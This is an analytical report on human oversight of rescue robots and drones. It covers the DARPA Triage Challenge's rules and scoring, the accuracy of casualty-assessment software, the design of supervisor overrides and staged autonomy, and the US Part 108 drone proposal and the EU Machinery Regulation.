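(The rules are inconsistent about viewing. One passage lets supervisors see all data, another bars the whole crew from casualty reports, and the summary table allows viewing in the medic runs only. At the gates, crews could see casualty locations but no other findings.)

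No team member could confirm or reject a triage category, mark a casualty on an image or submit a report by hand. In the Subterranean Challenge, by contrast, MARBLE's supervisor had added five objects that the software had missed. If a triage supervisor noticed a bleeding leg in the live video, she could only drive the robot to a better angle and hope that the software detected the wound. This was allowed because positioning a sensor counted as navigation.

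A team earned 15 bonus points in a medic run if its robots worked autonomously for at least 60% of the time. Officials counted every second that a supervisor spent within 4 feet of the base station's table as remote driving, so just being near the table could lose a team the bonus. The 40% limit on remote driving was fairly generous, though. MARBLE's supervisor drove for 30% of the 2021 final, which would have been within it.

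The ban makes sense for a contest meant to measure software. A rescue service could use the same robots and put a paramedic at the base station to check the images, but the contest can't show how much that would help.

### What happened after an emergency stop

An emergency stop did not automatically remove a robot from the run. When the crew triggered one, a ground robot had to halt within 30 seconds and stay put until an operator took manual control, while a drone had to hover or fly back to its launch point. DARPA's officials could also trigger a stop that paused all of a team's ground robots, and they could let the unaffected ones restart once the danger had passed. The officials' stop had to leave power on so that legged robots would not fall over, as the humanoids of 2015 risked doing after a plain stop.

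The consequences depended on the cause. If a robot hit a casualty, the whole run ended. If it only came too close, the course official decided whether it could continue. A robot could not continue if it crossed the boundary of the permitted area or if officials judged that its team could no longer operate it safely. If a safety officer landed a drone to protect people, it stayed on the ground until the end of the run.

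DARPA also advised teams to program small drones to land where they were if they lost their link inside a building. The usual response is to fly back to the launch point, but indoors this makes a crash much more likely. Landing is safer for anyone nearby, but the drone could not take off again during that run to search the remaining rooms.

### One report, from the sensor to the medic

Tucker (2026), also writing for the university, describes a RoboScout demonstration in Lorton, Virginia, in the summer before the final. The organisers had staged a 13-vehicle pile-up with about two dozen casualties. Two drones and three legged robots searched it for ten minutes while James Martin, a trauma medic, watched his tablet from the sideline. Red pins marked urgent casualties, yellow pins less urgent ones and black pins the dead. The first pin was yellow and had no picture yet. A red one followed,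 listing severe bleeding, breathing trouble and an amputation. Martin and his partner divided the casualties by number and ran in.

RoboScout's leader, Derek Paley, gives only an outline of the software that turns sensor readings into a pin, calling it an "inference engine" that also deduces conditions the sensors can't observe. Team Chiron, a competitor from Carnegie Mellon University, describes its own system more fully in *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025). In that system, separate programs each judge one sign, such as bleeding or whether the eyes are open. A Bayesian network, a model of how likely the signs are to occur together, then fills in whatever the programs could not determine.

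Combining Chiron's design with the rules of the 2026 final shows where a person could catch a mistake:

| Step | Possible error | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors record the casualty from a distance | Clothing or rubble hides the wound | The supervisor, who could only move the robot |
| Programs judge each sign | A wrong answer, or none | Nobody with the power to correct it |
| The network fills the gaps | A wrong guess | A medic, if the screen marks guesses as guesses |
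| The report reaches the tablet | The category does not match the picture | A medic, if there is a picture and time to study it |
| The medic reaches the casualty | The category was wrong | The medic, by examining the person |

Teams had to attach an image to every report they sent to DARPA for scoring, but the minimum for the medic's screen was a location, an urgent or non-urgent label, and whether the person had severe bleeding or trouble breathing.

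The network is the least visible of these steps. It rests on the formula

*P*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) = ∏ *P*(*X*ᵢ | parents of *X*ᵢ)

which builds the probability of a complete set of signs from the probability of each sign given its direct causes. Three emergency medicine experts helped set these values, because no suitable data existed. One of them is a 70% chance that a person with a head wound has closed eyes.

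Suppose that 20% of casualties have head wounds and that 10% of those without one have closed eyes (both numbers are invented). A robot can see a man's eyes but not the rest of his head. If his eyes are closed, the chance of a head wound is 0.14/(0.14 + 0.08), or 64%, and the system reports a wound. If they are open, the chance is about 8%, and it reports a normal head. This guess is sensible, but it misses the 30% of casualties with hidden head wounds whose eyes are open. On a screen that shows only the result, "normal" looks the same whether or not a camera examined the head.

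### How often the robots were right

The most detailed accuracy figures come from Chiron's first competition, in 2024, where it finished fourth of 11 teams. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) compares the team's detectors alone with its full system on 20 casualties, each with nine signs to report.

| Sign | Detectors alone: correct / reported | With the network: correct / reported |
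|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 6 / 12 | 12 / 19 |
| Respiratory distress | 5 / 6 | 16 / 19 |
| Head injury | 0 / 0 | 15 / 19 |
| Torso injury | 0 / 0 | 11 / 19 |
| Response by movement | 0 / 0 | 8 / 19 |
| All nine signs | 25 / 55 | 96 / 171 |

The paper's main result is that overall triage accuracy rose from 14% to 53%. Unreported signs count as errors in this measure, so most of the improvement came from reporting more signs. Among the signs the system reported, accuracy rose only from 46% to 56%. The detectors reported nothing about head injuries, so the system inferred all 19 head assessments from other signs and got four wrong.

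The system correctly assessed severe bleeding, the most urgent sign, in 12 of 19 cases. Random guessing between "bleeding" and "not bleeding" would do at least that well almost one time in five. The table also doesn't separate missed cases of severe bleeding from false alarms, and a medic would most want to know about the missed cases.

These 2024 results are a poor estimate of how accurate RoboScout was in Texas. The scoring favoured guessing, since a wrong answer received no fewer points than a blank one. The results are also two years older than the final, exclude a third run in which the hardware failed, and come from a team that did not win.

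DARPA's *Systems Competition* results page for the 2025 event lists totals of 728 points for Battelle's team, 630 for RoboScout and 357 for Chiron. These totals rank the teams but can't be converted into a share of casualties assessed correctly. On 23 November 2026, ten days after the awards, DARPA's *Systems Competition* page for the final explained the scoring but gave no results. Herschbach mentions that RoboScout also won the $12,500 prize for vital signs. To win it, a team had to measure both heart rate and breathing rate correctly in at least three casualties, which is a low minimum. The number RoboScout measured correctly is unpublished.

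### The casualty without a red pin

The robots never found one of Chiron's 20 casualties, so that person received no assessment, and a medic relying on a tablet would not have known about them.

A false alarm tends to get corrected. A red pin on a man with a bruised arm brings a medic to him, and the medic sees the mistake within seconds, though the visit wastes time that someone else may have needed. But the medic has no reason to go to an urgent casualty who has a yellow pin or no pin. The first of the five steps of an intervention then never happens, so *t*(notice) has no upper limit.

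As an invented example, suppose that eight of 24 casualties are urgent. The robots put red pins on seven people, five of them correctly. They give two urgent casualties yellow pins and miss another entirely. Medics who visit every red pin will find two errors and may conclude that the system is right five times out of seven and errs on the side of caution. The three errors most likely to kill someone involve people the medics haven't visited. With experience, the medics would learn about the system's false alarms much faster than about the urgent casualties it underrates or misses.

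During his run in Lorton, Martin found a wound by chance. He was treating a manikin with an arm severed above the wrist, and when he cut off its clothes to apply a tourniquet, blood burst from a second wound in the upper thigh. Tucker does not report whether the robots had detected this wound. If it had been the only injury and the clothing had hidden it from the sensors, the casualty might have had to wait behind those marked with red pins.

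A blank area on the map is just as hard to interpret. A robot may have searched a stairwell and found nobody, or no robot may have gone in, and the rules did not require the medic's screen to show which. Medics at a real site have other sources of information. In Lorton, a man shouted through the smoke that someone was stuck in a truck and couldn't breathe. But unconscious people can't shout, and a medic hurrying between pins may stop listening for shouts. In the simulated searches described earlier, students with good alarms similarly used the cameras less.

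An independent count of the people at the scene would reveal some cases where the robots missed someone. *ATRACT* (2026), a battlefield triage project with a human in the loop, combines drone sensing with sensors that soldiers wear. If every soldier wore one, software could list anyone the drones had not found, but nobody has a comparable record of the people on a street after a tornado.

In the contest, a system could query DARPA for the locations of casualties who had died since the start of the run. A team could therefore learn for certain that its robots had missed someone, but only after that person had died.

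### The price of a wrong or late report

At the first gate, a correct report lost value steadily as time passed. In a run of length *R* with *C* casualties, finding one of them at time *t* earned roughly

100/*C* × (1 − *t*/*R*)

points. With 20 casualties and the gate's 15 minutes, a find after 3 minutes was worth 4 points and one after 12 minutes was worth 1. A missed casualty earned nothing. A false report took away half of what a correct one would have earned at the same moment.

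Rapid triage worked the same way, with a penalty for a wrong category. Calling a bleeding casualty non-urgent incurred the same penalty as calling a healthy person urgent, although the first mistake could kill someone and the second would waste a medic's visit. Teams could not retract or revise a report at the gates, but in the medic runs they could update the evacuation priority, and only the last version counted.

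These numbers also determine when a guess pays. If *p* is the chance that a category is right, reporting it gains points on average when

*p* − 0.5 × (1 − *p*) > 0

or when *p* is above one third. A team that wanted to win therefore had reason to report categories that were more likely wrong than right, unless waiting for a better look would raise the odds enough to justify the delay. A medic would probably want to know which pins those were.

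The medic runs added a measure of patient outcomes, the share of casualties with fatal injuries whom a medic reached in time to treat, which made up 20% of the score. The speed and accuracy of the robots' location and triage reports made up 50%, and evacuation decisions made up 30%. The bonus for autonomy was added to this score and was worth as much as reaching three-quarters of these casualties in time. A team could therefore win without its medics having saved the most people. It is impossible to tell whether RoboScout's medics did, because the separate scores are not available.

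### Medics with and without the robots

After the final, DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said that the contest had "decisively proven" the advantage of teams of humans and machines. Herschbach reports this claim without any figures. Showing an advantage requires a comparison, and DARPA's rules describe no run in which medics worked the same course without robots.

The earlier evidence also lacks a comparison with medics working without robots. DARPA (2025) announced that medics and robots had worked together for the first time at that year's event, but published no such comparison. Battelle says that its system earned "high praise from medics". Martin called the live pictures "game-changing" and pointed out that the woman with the thigh wound would have died without immediate care, but nobody repeated the pile-up with medics who had no tablets. Most of these systems were also built to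 report to a scoring computer. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025), on the University of Pennsylvania's entry, mentions only that the system's assessments "could also be sent to first responders".

Two groups of medics could work the same courses, one with the robots and one without, while observers count how many urgent casualties each group reaches in time and how many it overlooks. The number overlooked would show whether medics who follow pins miss people they would otherwise have found. This comparison would cost little for a contest with a $1.5 million prize.

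The start of the run would need care, however, because in the final the robots searched for ten minutes before the medics could enter, and no casualty's condition worsened until they entered. At a real disaster, people bleed during those ten minutes, so letting the robots search first avoids harmful delay only if the medics would still have been on their way.

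## Designing an override that works, and granting autonomy in stages

Supervisors in the Triage Challenge could stop a robot or steer it elsewhere, but neither action corrected a wrong triage category. A supervisor can therefore have working controls without a meaningful override. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have tried to work out what else she needs.

### Six conditions and one button

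Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person can do this only if she meets four conditions:

- causal power: she can change something that matters about the system or its effects;
- epistemic access: she knows enough to see the risk and to know what would reduce it;
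- self-control: she can choose an action and carry it through, which an exhausted or badly bored person may be unable to do;
- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. A supervisor who lacks one of them isn't responsible for the outcome, even if the mission plan names her as in charge. They also warn against "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button.

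Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, look at the whole system of people and machines instead. They wrote mainly about weapons but meant their two conditions to apply more widely. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the relevant facts. As an example of a system that responds to the wrong facts, they describe software that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and so gave correct answers only until someone showed it a husky in the snow.

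The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

We can apply these conditions to a button in DroneResponse, a system of search drones from the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. When a drone changes its behaviour by itself, a box on the control screen can show the reason, and the supervisor can press the button to suspend the change. Suppose a drone mistakes a ball for a person, as in one of the project's simulated missions, and stops searching to follow it.

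| Condition | What the "suspend" button requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Pressing it sends the drone back to its search | The drone detects the same ball a second later and follows it again |
| Epistemic access | The supervisor can see that the object is a ball | The picture is too small or arrives too late |
| Self-control | She can give this drone her attention | She is too tired to keep her mind on the screen |
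| Fitting intentions | She wants the search to succeed | She has to write a report about every override, so she leaves the drone alone |
| Tracking | The drone's behaviour depends on whether following the object helps to find the missing person | The drone follows anything with roughly the right shape |
| Tracing | Someone knows how often the drone makes this mistake and accepts responsibility for using it | Nobody ever tested it on a beach full of balls |

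The two accounts seem to disagree about acting on reflex, but their examples involve equally fast reactions to different things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote an earlier paper's example of someone "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", and say that this isn't control. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when the supervisor of a factory robot sees that a worker is in danger and slams the stop button.

 

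The accounts differ more over a drone that has lost contact. Its supervisor has no causal power, so by the four conditions she isn't overseeing it. Under tracking and tracing, the drone can still be under human control if its fallback behaviour does what the people who chose it had good reason to want. CSIRO's supervisor did something like this by lowering the priority of the train tracks before a robot went out of range. A manufacturer could abuse the idea by claiming that every robot is under control because its engineers meant well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven guard against this by requiring the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive. MARBLE's fixed safety radius would have failed that test at the narrow cave, because it kept the robot out when the supervisor had good reason to send it in.

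### DroneResponse and its explanations

The Notre Dame researchers developed DroneResponse with South Bend firefighters (*Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones*, 2020). They describe the supervisor as a "human on the loop". The drones make and carry out their own decisions. For example, a drone that detects mist flies lower and more slowly so that its camera can still pick out people. The supervisor can give the drones a new plan, override a decision, withdraw a permission or take temporary control.

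Vierhauser, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems*, identified errors that arise between the person and the drone and organised them into hazard trees. For the button above, a branch might run from "the drone leaves its search area" to "the supervisor does not suspend a false detection", then to "the supervisor cannot make out the object". In their study, the trees covered a wide variety of drone missions and helped users identify hazards. This is good evidence that the trees work as a checklist, but it doesn't show that drones designed with them have fewer accidents.

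One way to improve a supervisor's understanding is to explain what each drone is doing and why. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) first tried this on 26 students, 83% of whom couldn't understand or check all the events that happened at the same time. The researchers then changed the screen so that a short note beside the drone gave the event and the response, and the detailed box with video frames appeared only when the drone's confidence in its decision fell below a threshold.

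They tested the new version with recordings of simulated missions, each about 90 seconds long. Seventy-eight people recruited online, none with drone experience, watched one recording each, and seven people who worked with drones watched all five. When two drones reacted to events at once, 64% of the online group understood both reactions from the short notes, compared with 48% from the detailed boxes. With so few people per recording, that gap could easily be due to chance, but many participants also complained that things happened too fast.

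More worryingly, most of the experts missed a drone's mistake in two of the recordings. In the one with two short notes, a drone reported mist that wasn't there. Six of the seven experts knew what both drones were doing, but only two noticed that one of them was wrong. In the other recording, a drone followed an object it had mistaken for a person, and five of the seven accepted the mistake.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more inclined to believe the drones. Their study can't show this, because it had no recording without an explanation for comparison. Poor pictures may also have contributed, since the most common complaint about the recording with the false person was that objects were hard to recognise. The results show that a supervisor can follow what a drone is doing without realising that it should stop.

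They also expose a weakness in the confidence threshold. The drone reported the false mist with high confidence, so the screen left out the detailed box and gave the supervisor the least evidence about the decision she most needed to question.

In August 2022 the developers gave a live outdoor demonstration of the system with a fire department's water-rescue team. *A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (2023) describes four drones that each searched an assigned area, looked for people with onboard software and streamed video when they had a possible sighting. The demonstration showed that the parts could work together outside a simulator, with rescuers present, but it is weaker evidence about overrides. Measuring how well overrides work would require planting errors, as the researchers did in the recordings, and counting how many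 the supervisor corrected in time.

### Who may switch the controls

Engineers at the University of Birmingham studied a simpler override, a button that passes control between the person and the robot. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) had 24 people drive a simulated wheeled robot through a maze and back, and 23 of them produced usable data.

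Each person did the run in three ways: with only a joystick, by clicking destinations on a map for the robot to drive to, and with a button to switch between the two. In one part of the maze, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made its autonomous driving worse. In another part, they distracted the person with ten cards, each showing two 3D shapes, and asked whether the shapes were the same object seen from different angles. Participants had to give the cards priority over driving.

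| Control | Average time | Average collisions | Rated workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 429.6 s | 2.43 | 47.8 |
| Robot drives to chosen points | 483.9 s | 0.61 | 35.2 |
| Person can switch | 413.6 s | 0.57 | 41.4 |

Being able to switch saved only 16 seconds compared with the joystick, but it cut collisions by about three quarters. Most of the joystick collisions happened while people were trying to drive and do the cards at the same time. Participants found switching harder work than leaving the driving to the robot, and several said it was more stressful but also more fun.

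The maze favoured switching because the robot and the person were never in trouble at the same time, so one could always take over from the other. In a collapsed building, dust confuses the scanner and spoils the camera picture at the same time. Participants had also passed a driving test with both the noise and the cards before they started, so they could recognise both problems. The experiment shows that trained people choose well when one of the two options is good, but it didn't test what they do when both are bad.

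A supervisor who is absorbed in something else may not think to press the button, so the Birmingham group proposed letting the software switch control as well. In one version of this idea, the software compares the robot's progress towards its goal with the best progress it could be making, and switches control between the supervisor and the software when the gap gets too large. This assumes that the software knows the goal and the map, and that whichever takes over can cope with the cause of the delay.

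In the group's later experiments, described at the start, the person and the software sometimes made conflicting switches on a real robot. A rule based on progress could cause this. If a supervisor takes the joystick and stops to look at a shape under a desk, the robot makes no progress, and the software may treat her as a driver in difficulty and take control back. She then has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, because the button works but its effect doesn't last. The software could announce a switch a few seconds ahead and let her refuse it, or leave her in control for a set time after she has taken over. Either rule would reduce the benefit of automatic switching when she really is incapacitated, but that seems acceptable where the robot can stop and wait.

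### Asking for help early enough

A robot can also hand over control by requesting help. In one of the DroneResponse recordings, after a drone's command to fly home had failed, the interface showed a blinking icon and a message that the drone needed human control to prevent a crash. Six of the seven experts noticed and said they would have taken over. But the request came only after the failure, and because the experts were watching a recording, nobody knows whether they would have saved the drone.

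How early the robot has to request help depends on how long the supervisor needs to respond. If she takes 30 seconds to turn to the robot, understand the problem and send a command that works, a robot moving at 0.25 metres per second will have covered 7.5 metres. If it can recognise a dangerous floor only within 5 metres, it can't ask in time at that speed. It has to slow down to about 0.17 metres per second or, where standing still is safe, stop and then ask.

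The robot's software also needs a way to detect when a decision is uncertain. The usual method is to set a confidence threshold below which the robot requests human help. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the decisions made with 80% confidence turn out to be right. The drone that reported the false mist had high confidence in a wrong decision, so a threshold would not have made it request help.

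Sterz and colleagues describe a more careful method called conformal prediction. The software proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the software acts on it; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. In some tasks, the person and machine together were more accurate when the person could choose only from the proposed set.

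To build the sets, engineers run the software on examples whose answers they know and record the probability it gave to each right answer. They then set a cut-off low enough to include the right answer in, for example, 90% of cases. With a cut-off of 0.3, a drone that gives "person" 0.9 and "ball" 0.08 keeps only "person" and starts following. If it gives "person" 0.55 and "ball" 0.4, it keeps both and asks. The 90% is an average over all cases, so some sets with a single answer will still be wrong. The rate also holds only if the new pictures resemble the examples, which is hard to guarantee in a disaster.

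Every request costs attention, and too many of them teach people to ignore the next one. A simple rule is to ask when

*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the robot is wrong, *h* is the chance that the supervisor would correct it, *L* is the loss if nobody does, and *c* is the loss from interrupting her. If following a ball wastes ten minutes of searching and a request takes one minute, the drone should ask whenever *p* is above 10%, provided she always catches the error. If she catches two errors in seven, as the experts did with the false person, the threshold rises to 35%.

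So the worse a supervisor is at checking, the less often it makes sense to ask her. Raising *h* is a better remedy than asking less often, for instance by sending a sharp picture with the request rather than only the drone's conclusion. Where a mistake could kill someone, *L* is so large that almost any doubt justifies a request. But with several robots, requests queue up just as faults do.

A designer can avoid deciding when a robot should ask its operator by making it always ask. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), one operator, supported by a software adviser, runs a simulated search with a fleet of drones and has to approve suspected targets. Requiring approval makes sense when detections are rare and a wrong one has serious consequences, but every false detection adds to the operator's work. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured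 whether rescue robots ask early enough, or how many needless requests a crew will put up with.

### Promotion and demotion

All these designs depend on knowing what the robot can be left to do. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022) documented an exercise by KHG, the German nuclear emergency service, whose robots had no autonomous functions at the time. Responders were reluctant to adopt any without systematic evaluation, but KHG's professional operators were interested in adding autonomy gradually while keeping a person involved.

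Staged autonomy turns this into a procedure. A team picks a limited task and decides beforehand what counts as a failure, how much evidence it wants, and what will send the robot back to an earlier stage. For climbing stairs, the stages might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Stage | What the robot may do | Evidence needed to move up | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person drives, and the software only displays what it would have done | An instructor finds no dangerous suggestion in 60 climbs | – |
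| 2 | The robot climbs after the supervisor approves each flight | 300 climbs without a fall | A fall |
| 3 | The robot climbs unasked while the supervisor watches | 1,000 climbs without a fall, some with the link switched off | A fall, or several takeovers in a day |
| 4 | The robot climbs out of contact | – | A fall, or stairs of a kind nobody has tested |

Takeovers are hard to count because they hide what the robot would have done. Ignoring them makes the robot look better than it is, but counting each one as a failure gives a supervisor who wants the robot to have more autonomy a reason to wait too long before taking over. It seems best to record takeovers separately and have someone other than the supervisor review them. Moving the robot back to an earlier stage works only if the crew can still do the job that way, so people have to keep practising the earlier stages.

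Search-dog teams already grant independence in a similar way. Mott and Williams interviewed three handlers for *How Can Dog Handlers Help Us Understand the Future of Wilderness Search*. The handlers let a dog lead until it meets something it can't understand, such as lightning or a helicopter. One said that certifying a handler and dog takes many years. Another considered it essential that tests be double-blind, so that neither the handler nor the tester knows where the "missing" person is. Robot tests could easily do the same, which would help because a supervisor who knows where the mannequin is will find it hard not to help the robot, and an examiner who knows may give it away. However, three interviews can't show that certified dogs find more people, and the handlers complained that standards differ widely between teams.

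The closest thing to a common standard for robots is a set of graded test lanes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has colour-coded arenas for rescue robots, and the Birmingham maze imitated a yellow one. The RoboCupRescue Robot League's *2023 Championship, Bordeaux, France* (2023) sets out ten lanes, including ramps, gravel, stairs and doors, and the difficulty of some lanes can be adjusted. Operators can't see their robots. In the preliminary rounds, a robot does one lane at a time, crossing it up to ten times in ten minutes. The semi-finals combine several lanes into a mission, and the final uses all of them.

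A crossing earns four points if the robot drives itself and one if a person drives it. The operator may take over at any moment, finish the crossing for one point and let the robot try again on the next. This is a good way to encourage autonomy, because the robot loses little except time when an attempt fails. The same rule would be too lenient for deciding whether a robot may work alone, since the robot regains its autonomy immediately after every takeover.

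### What 300 clean hours prove

The league says its trials allow a "statistically significant number of task repetitions". Ten crossings are enough to compare robots roughly, but they provide little information about rare failures. A robot that fails one crossing in four has about a 6% chance of completing ten in a row.

The same reasoning gives a rule for longer tests. If a robot fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without a failure is *e*^(−λ*n*). The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean run, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

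*e*^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/*n*, or about 3/*n*

After 100 hours without a failure, the true failure rate could still be three per 100 hours. Showing that it is below one per 100 hours takes about 300 hours without a failure. With one failure, the total rises to about 474 hours, and with two, to about 630.

A good robot can also fail this test. One that breaks down on average once in 1,000 hours, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 hours. The rescue and military robots of the early 2000s averaged 6 to 20 hours between failures and would have had almost no chance of passing. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever a software update changes how the robot behaves.

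A rescue team that deploys for eight hours a year would need almost 38 years to accumulate 300 hours. Ten identical robots on a test site could do so in four eight-hour days. Most of the evidence for promotion will therefore have to come from test sites.

### The next disaster will be different

One objection is that no test site resembles the next disaster. The formula assumes that all hours are alike, so 300 hours in dry lanes are weak evidence of how a robot will perform in wet concrete dust. Chiou and colleagues found that real scenarios are often more complex and demanding than laboratory ones. Even in their exercise, two of the three trainees needed guidance from a team member standing near the robot, help that a real mission would lack.

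Test sites are more useful for ruling robots out than for approving them. A robot that falls on an intact staircase should not be sent onto a damaged one. Disaster sites also share some features, such as stairs, doors and gaps, even when the combination is new, so the team can limit each increase in autonomy to the features it has tested.

Real missions can add evidence too, if someone records what goes wrong. In *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Murphy, Manzini and Peres documented 51 human errors in 34 drone missions after Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022. None of the errors directly caused an aircraft to fail. By the same arithmetic, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as about 9% of missions, so even a well-documented disaster provides little evidence by itself. A robot that only displays what it would do, as in stage 1 above, could collect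 this kind of evidence on every mission without putting a casualty at risk.

The reply is weakest where granting more autonomy depends on someone noticing that conditions have left the tested range. Dog handlers do this when they trust a dog less on a hot, dry afternoon because they know scent rises in the heat. A supervisor could do the same for a robot if its developers told her what it had never been tested on and she could see enough of the building to recognise it. Once the link is gone, she can't do this, and the robot's software would have to detect unfamiliar conditions itself. That makes the last step, from watched to unwatched operation, much harder to justify with test hours than the earlier ones.

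## What regulators require: the US drone proposal and the EU rules on machinery and AI

A team that wants its robot to work unwatched needs legal permission as well as test results. The United States has a proposed rule for drones that fly out of sight, and the European Union has separate laws on machinery and artificial intelligence. None of the three requires the supervisor to be able to control the machine manually, and the US proposal would mostly forbid it.

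### Drones without pilots

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US airspace regulator, normally expects a certified remote pilot to keep a small drone in sight. Flying it out of sight requires a waiver. On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules to make flights beyond visual line of sight routine (FAA, 2025). Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December 2026 that the final version was still under review, with a deadline of 7 December. Its wording may differ from the proposal.

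The proposal replaces the pilot with two roles. An operations supervisor is responsible for the whole operation but doesn't control any aircraft. A flight coordinator watches the aircraft in flight, as a supervisor does with other robots. Neither person needs a pilot certificate. According to DroneXL (2025), which quotes the FAA's explanation of the proposal, an aircraft needs a flight coordinator only if the manufacturer's instructions require one. If the FAA accepted a design that didn't require one, the drone could fly with nobody monitoring it.

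Where there is a coordinator, the proposal limits how she can intervene. The FAA explains that its required "simplified user interaction" would "not permit pilot-in-the-loop designs that rely on manual control", which rules out joysticks. She could use buttons or a touchscreen, but only for "simple commands such as changes in air speed, altitude, and heading", so she couldn't fall back on teleoperation. By contrast, US federal regulations (eCFR) require the flight-deck equipment on airliners to let the crew intervene "in a manner appropriate to the task".

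The FAA argues that drone makers already rely on technology rather than human intervention to keep flights safe, partly because nobody on board can take control. Many operators disagree. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary of the public comments, reports warnings that the rule would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and halt operations that depend on skilled pilots. DroneXL (2025) proposes keeping most of Part 108 but adding a path for low-risk flights, in which a certified pilot flies by hand or uses simple pre-programmed routes.

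The FAA probably has the better case on avoiding collisions, because a coordinator would be steering by a delayed picture, and a similar delay was too much for the DarkStar's expert pilots. But a search drone also has to find people, and manual control can help with that. MARBLE's supervisor gained points by driving robots into places their software avoided. A coordinator could command a lower altitude to send a drone down through a gap in the trees, but if its software classified the gap as too narrow, she would have no other way to get it through.

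The FAA doesn't seem to have reopened this question. In a further notice in January 2026, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, it asked for more comments on right-of-way and on the devices aircraft use to signal their position to each other.

### How many drones, and for how long

The proposal sets no general limit on aircraft per coordinator. Pilot Institute, a training company, explains that manufacturers would publish the ratio in their operating instructions. This makes some sense, because the manufacturer should know best how often its drones need help. But its drones are also easier to sell if one employee can look after 20 of them instead of five.

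A ratio that seems safe on an ordinary day can also fail when many drones need attention at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each drone needs a minute of attention every half hour. Twenty drones would keep the coordinator busy two-thirds of the time, just under the 70% above which operators in earlier studies did significantly worse. If a sudden storm makes all 20 need a decision at once, the last one waits 19 minutes. The queueing estimates for ground robots assumed that faults occur independently, which isn't true in bad weather.

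The proposal would also allow a coordinator to be on duty for up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, which looks long beside Bainbridge's half-hour limit for watching a quiet display. The coordinator would need at least five hours of operating experience on the same make and model in the past 12 months, but would spend most of those hours watching because the aircraft is so automated. She would have no manual flying skill to lose, but she would still need to recognise a failure that triggers no alarm, which the airline pilots in Casner's study found hard.

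### Which rescue flights the proposal covers

Pilot Institute describes a "civic interest" permit that would cover disaster response. An operator with a government contract could fly up to 25 aircraft weighing at most 110 pounds (50 kilograms) each. In an emergency, the drones could fly over more densely populated areas than usual. Operators would have to apply at least 120 days ahead, so a company that applied after an earthquake could not get a permit in time to help.

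The permit is mainly useful to contractors. Public agencies can already fly under separate FAA authorisations, which the proposal isn't meant to replace, so a fire department with its own pilots could keep flying its drones manually. A department that relies on waivers under the ordinary small-drone rules would be worse off, because the FAA would stop issuing new waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight. DLA Piper also reports that public safety agencies objected to a country-of-origin requirement that would exclude most drones now in use. Others worried about the cost of paperwork for agencies with few resources.

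*Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) lists emergency response among the fields that Part 108 could transform. The proposal may do that for a contractor surveying a flooded county, but it would hardly affect the search of a collapsed apartment block, because Part 108 doesn't apply to ground robots and the FAA has traditionally treated flights inside buildings as outside its authority.

### The EU's supervisory function

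Ground robots fall under the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation introduces a category of "autonomous mobile machinery" for machines that can travel and work without constant interaction with an operator. A tracked search robot fits this definition, although the category is better suited to tractors and warehouse vehicles.

Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from it remotely and order it to stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state. The Regulation allows no other orders. The supervisor may give these orders only when she can see the machine's surroundings, directly or through something like a camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. The information she receives must give her a complete and accurate view of what the machine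 is doing and where it is, and must alert her to dangerous situations, including imminent ones.

These requirements cover much of what Endsley means by situation awareness, and they are stricter on this point than the US proposal. They may be impossible to meet inside a collapsed building, because a camera covered in concrete dust can't give a complete and accurate view, however well the manufacturer designed the display.

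The supervisor can't use this function to send the robot down a different corridor. A manufacturer could offer teleoperation as a separate mode with its own requirements, and MARBLE's supervisor would have needed that mode to send the robot into the cave. The machine must also carry out its safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor has given an order. This requirement protects a robot from mistakes like the takeovers that rolled CSIRO's robots over. But it would also have protected the cautious safety radius that kept MARBLE's robot out of the cave, if the engineers had classed that radius as a safety function.

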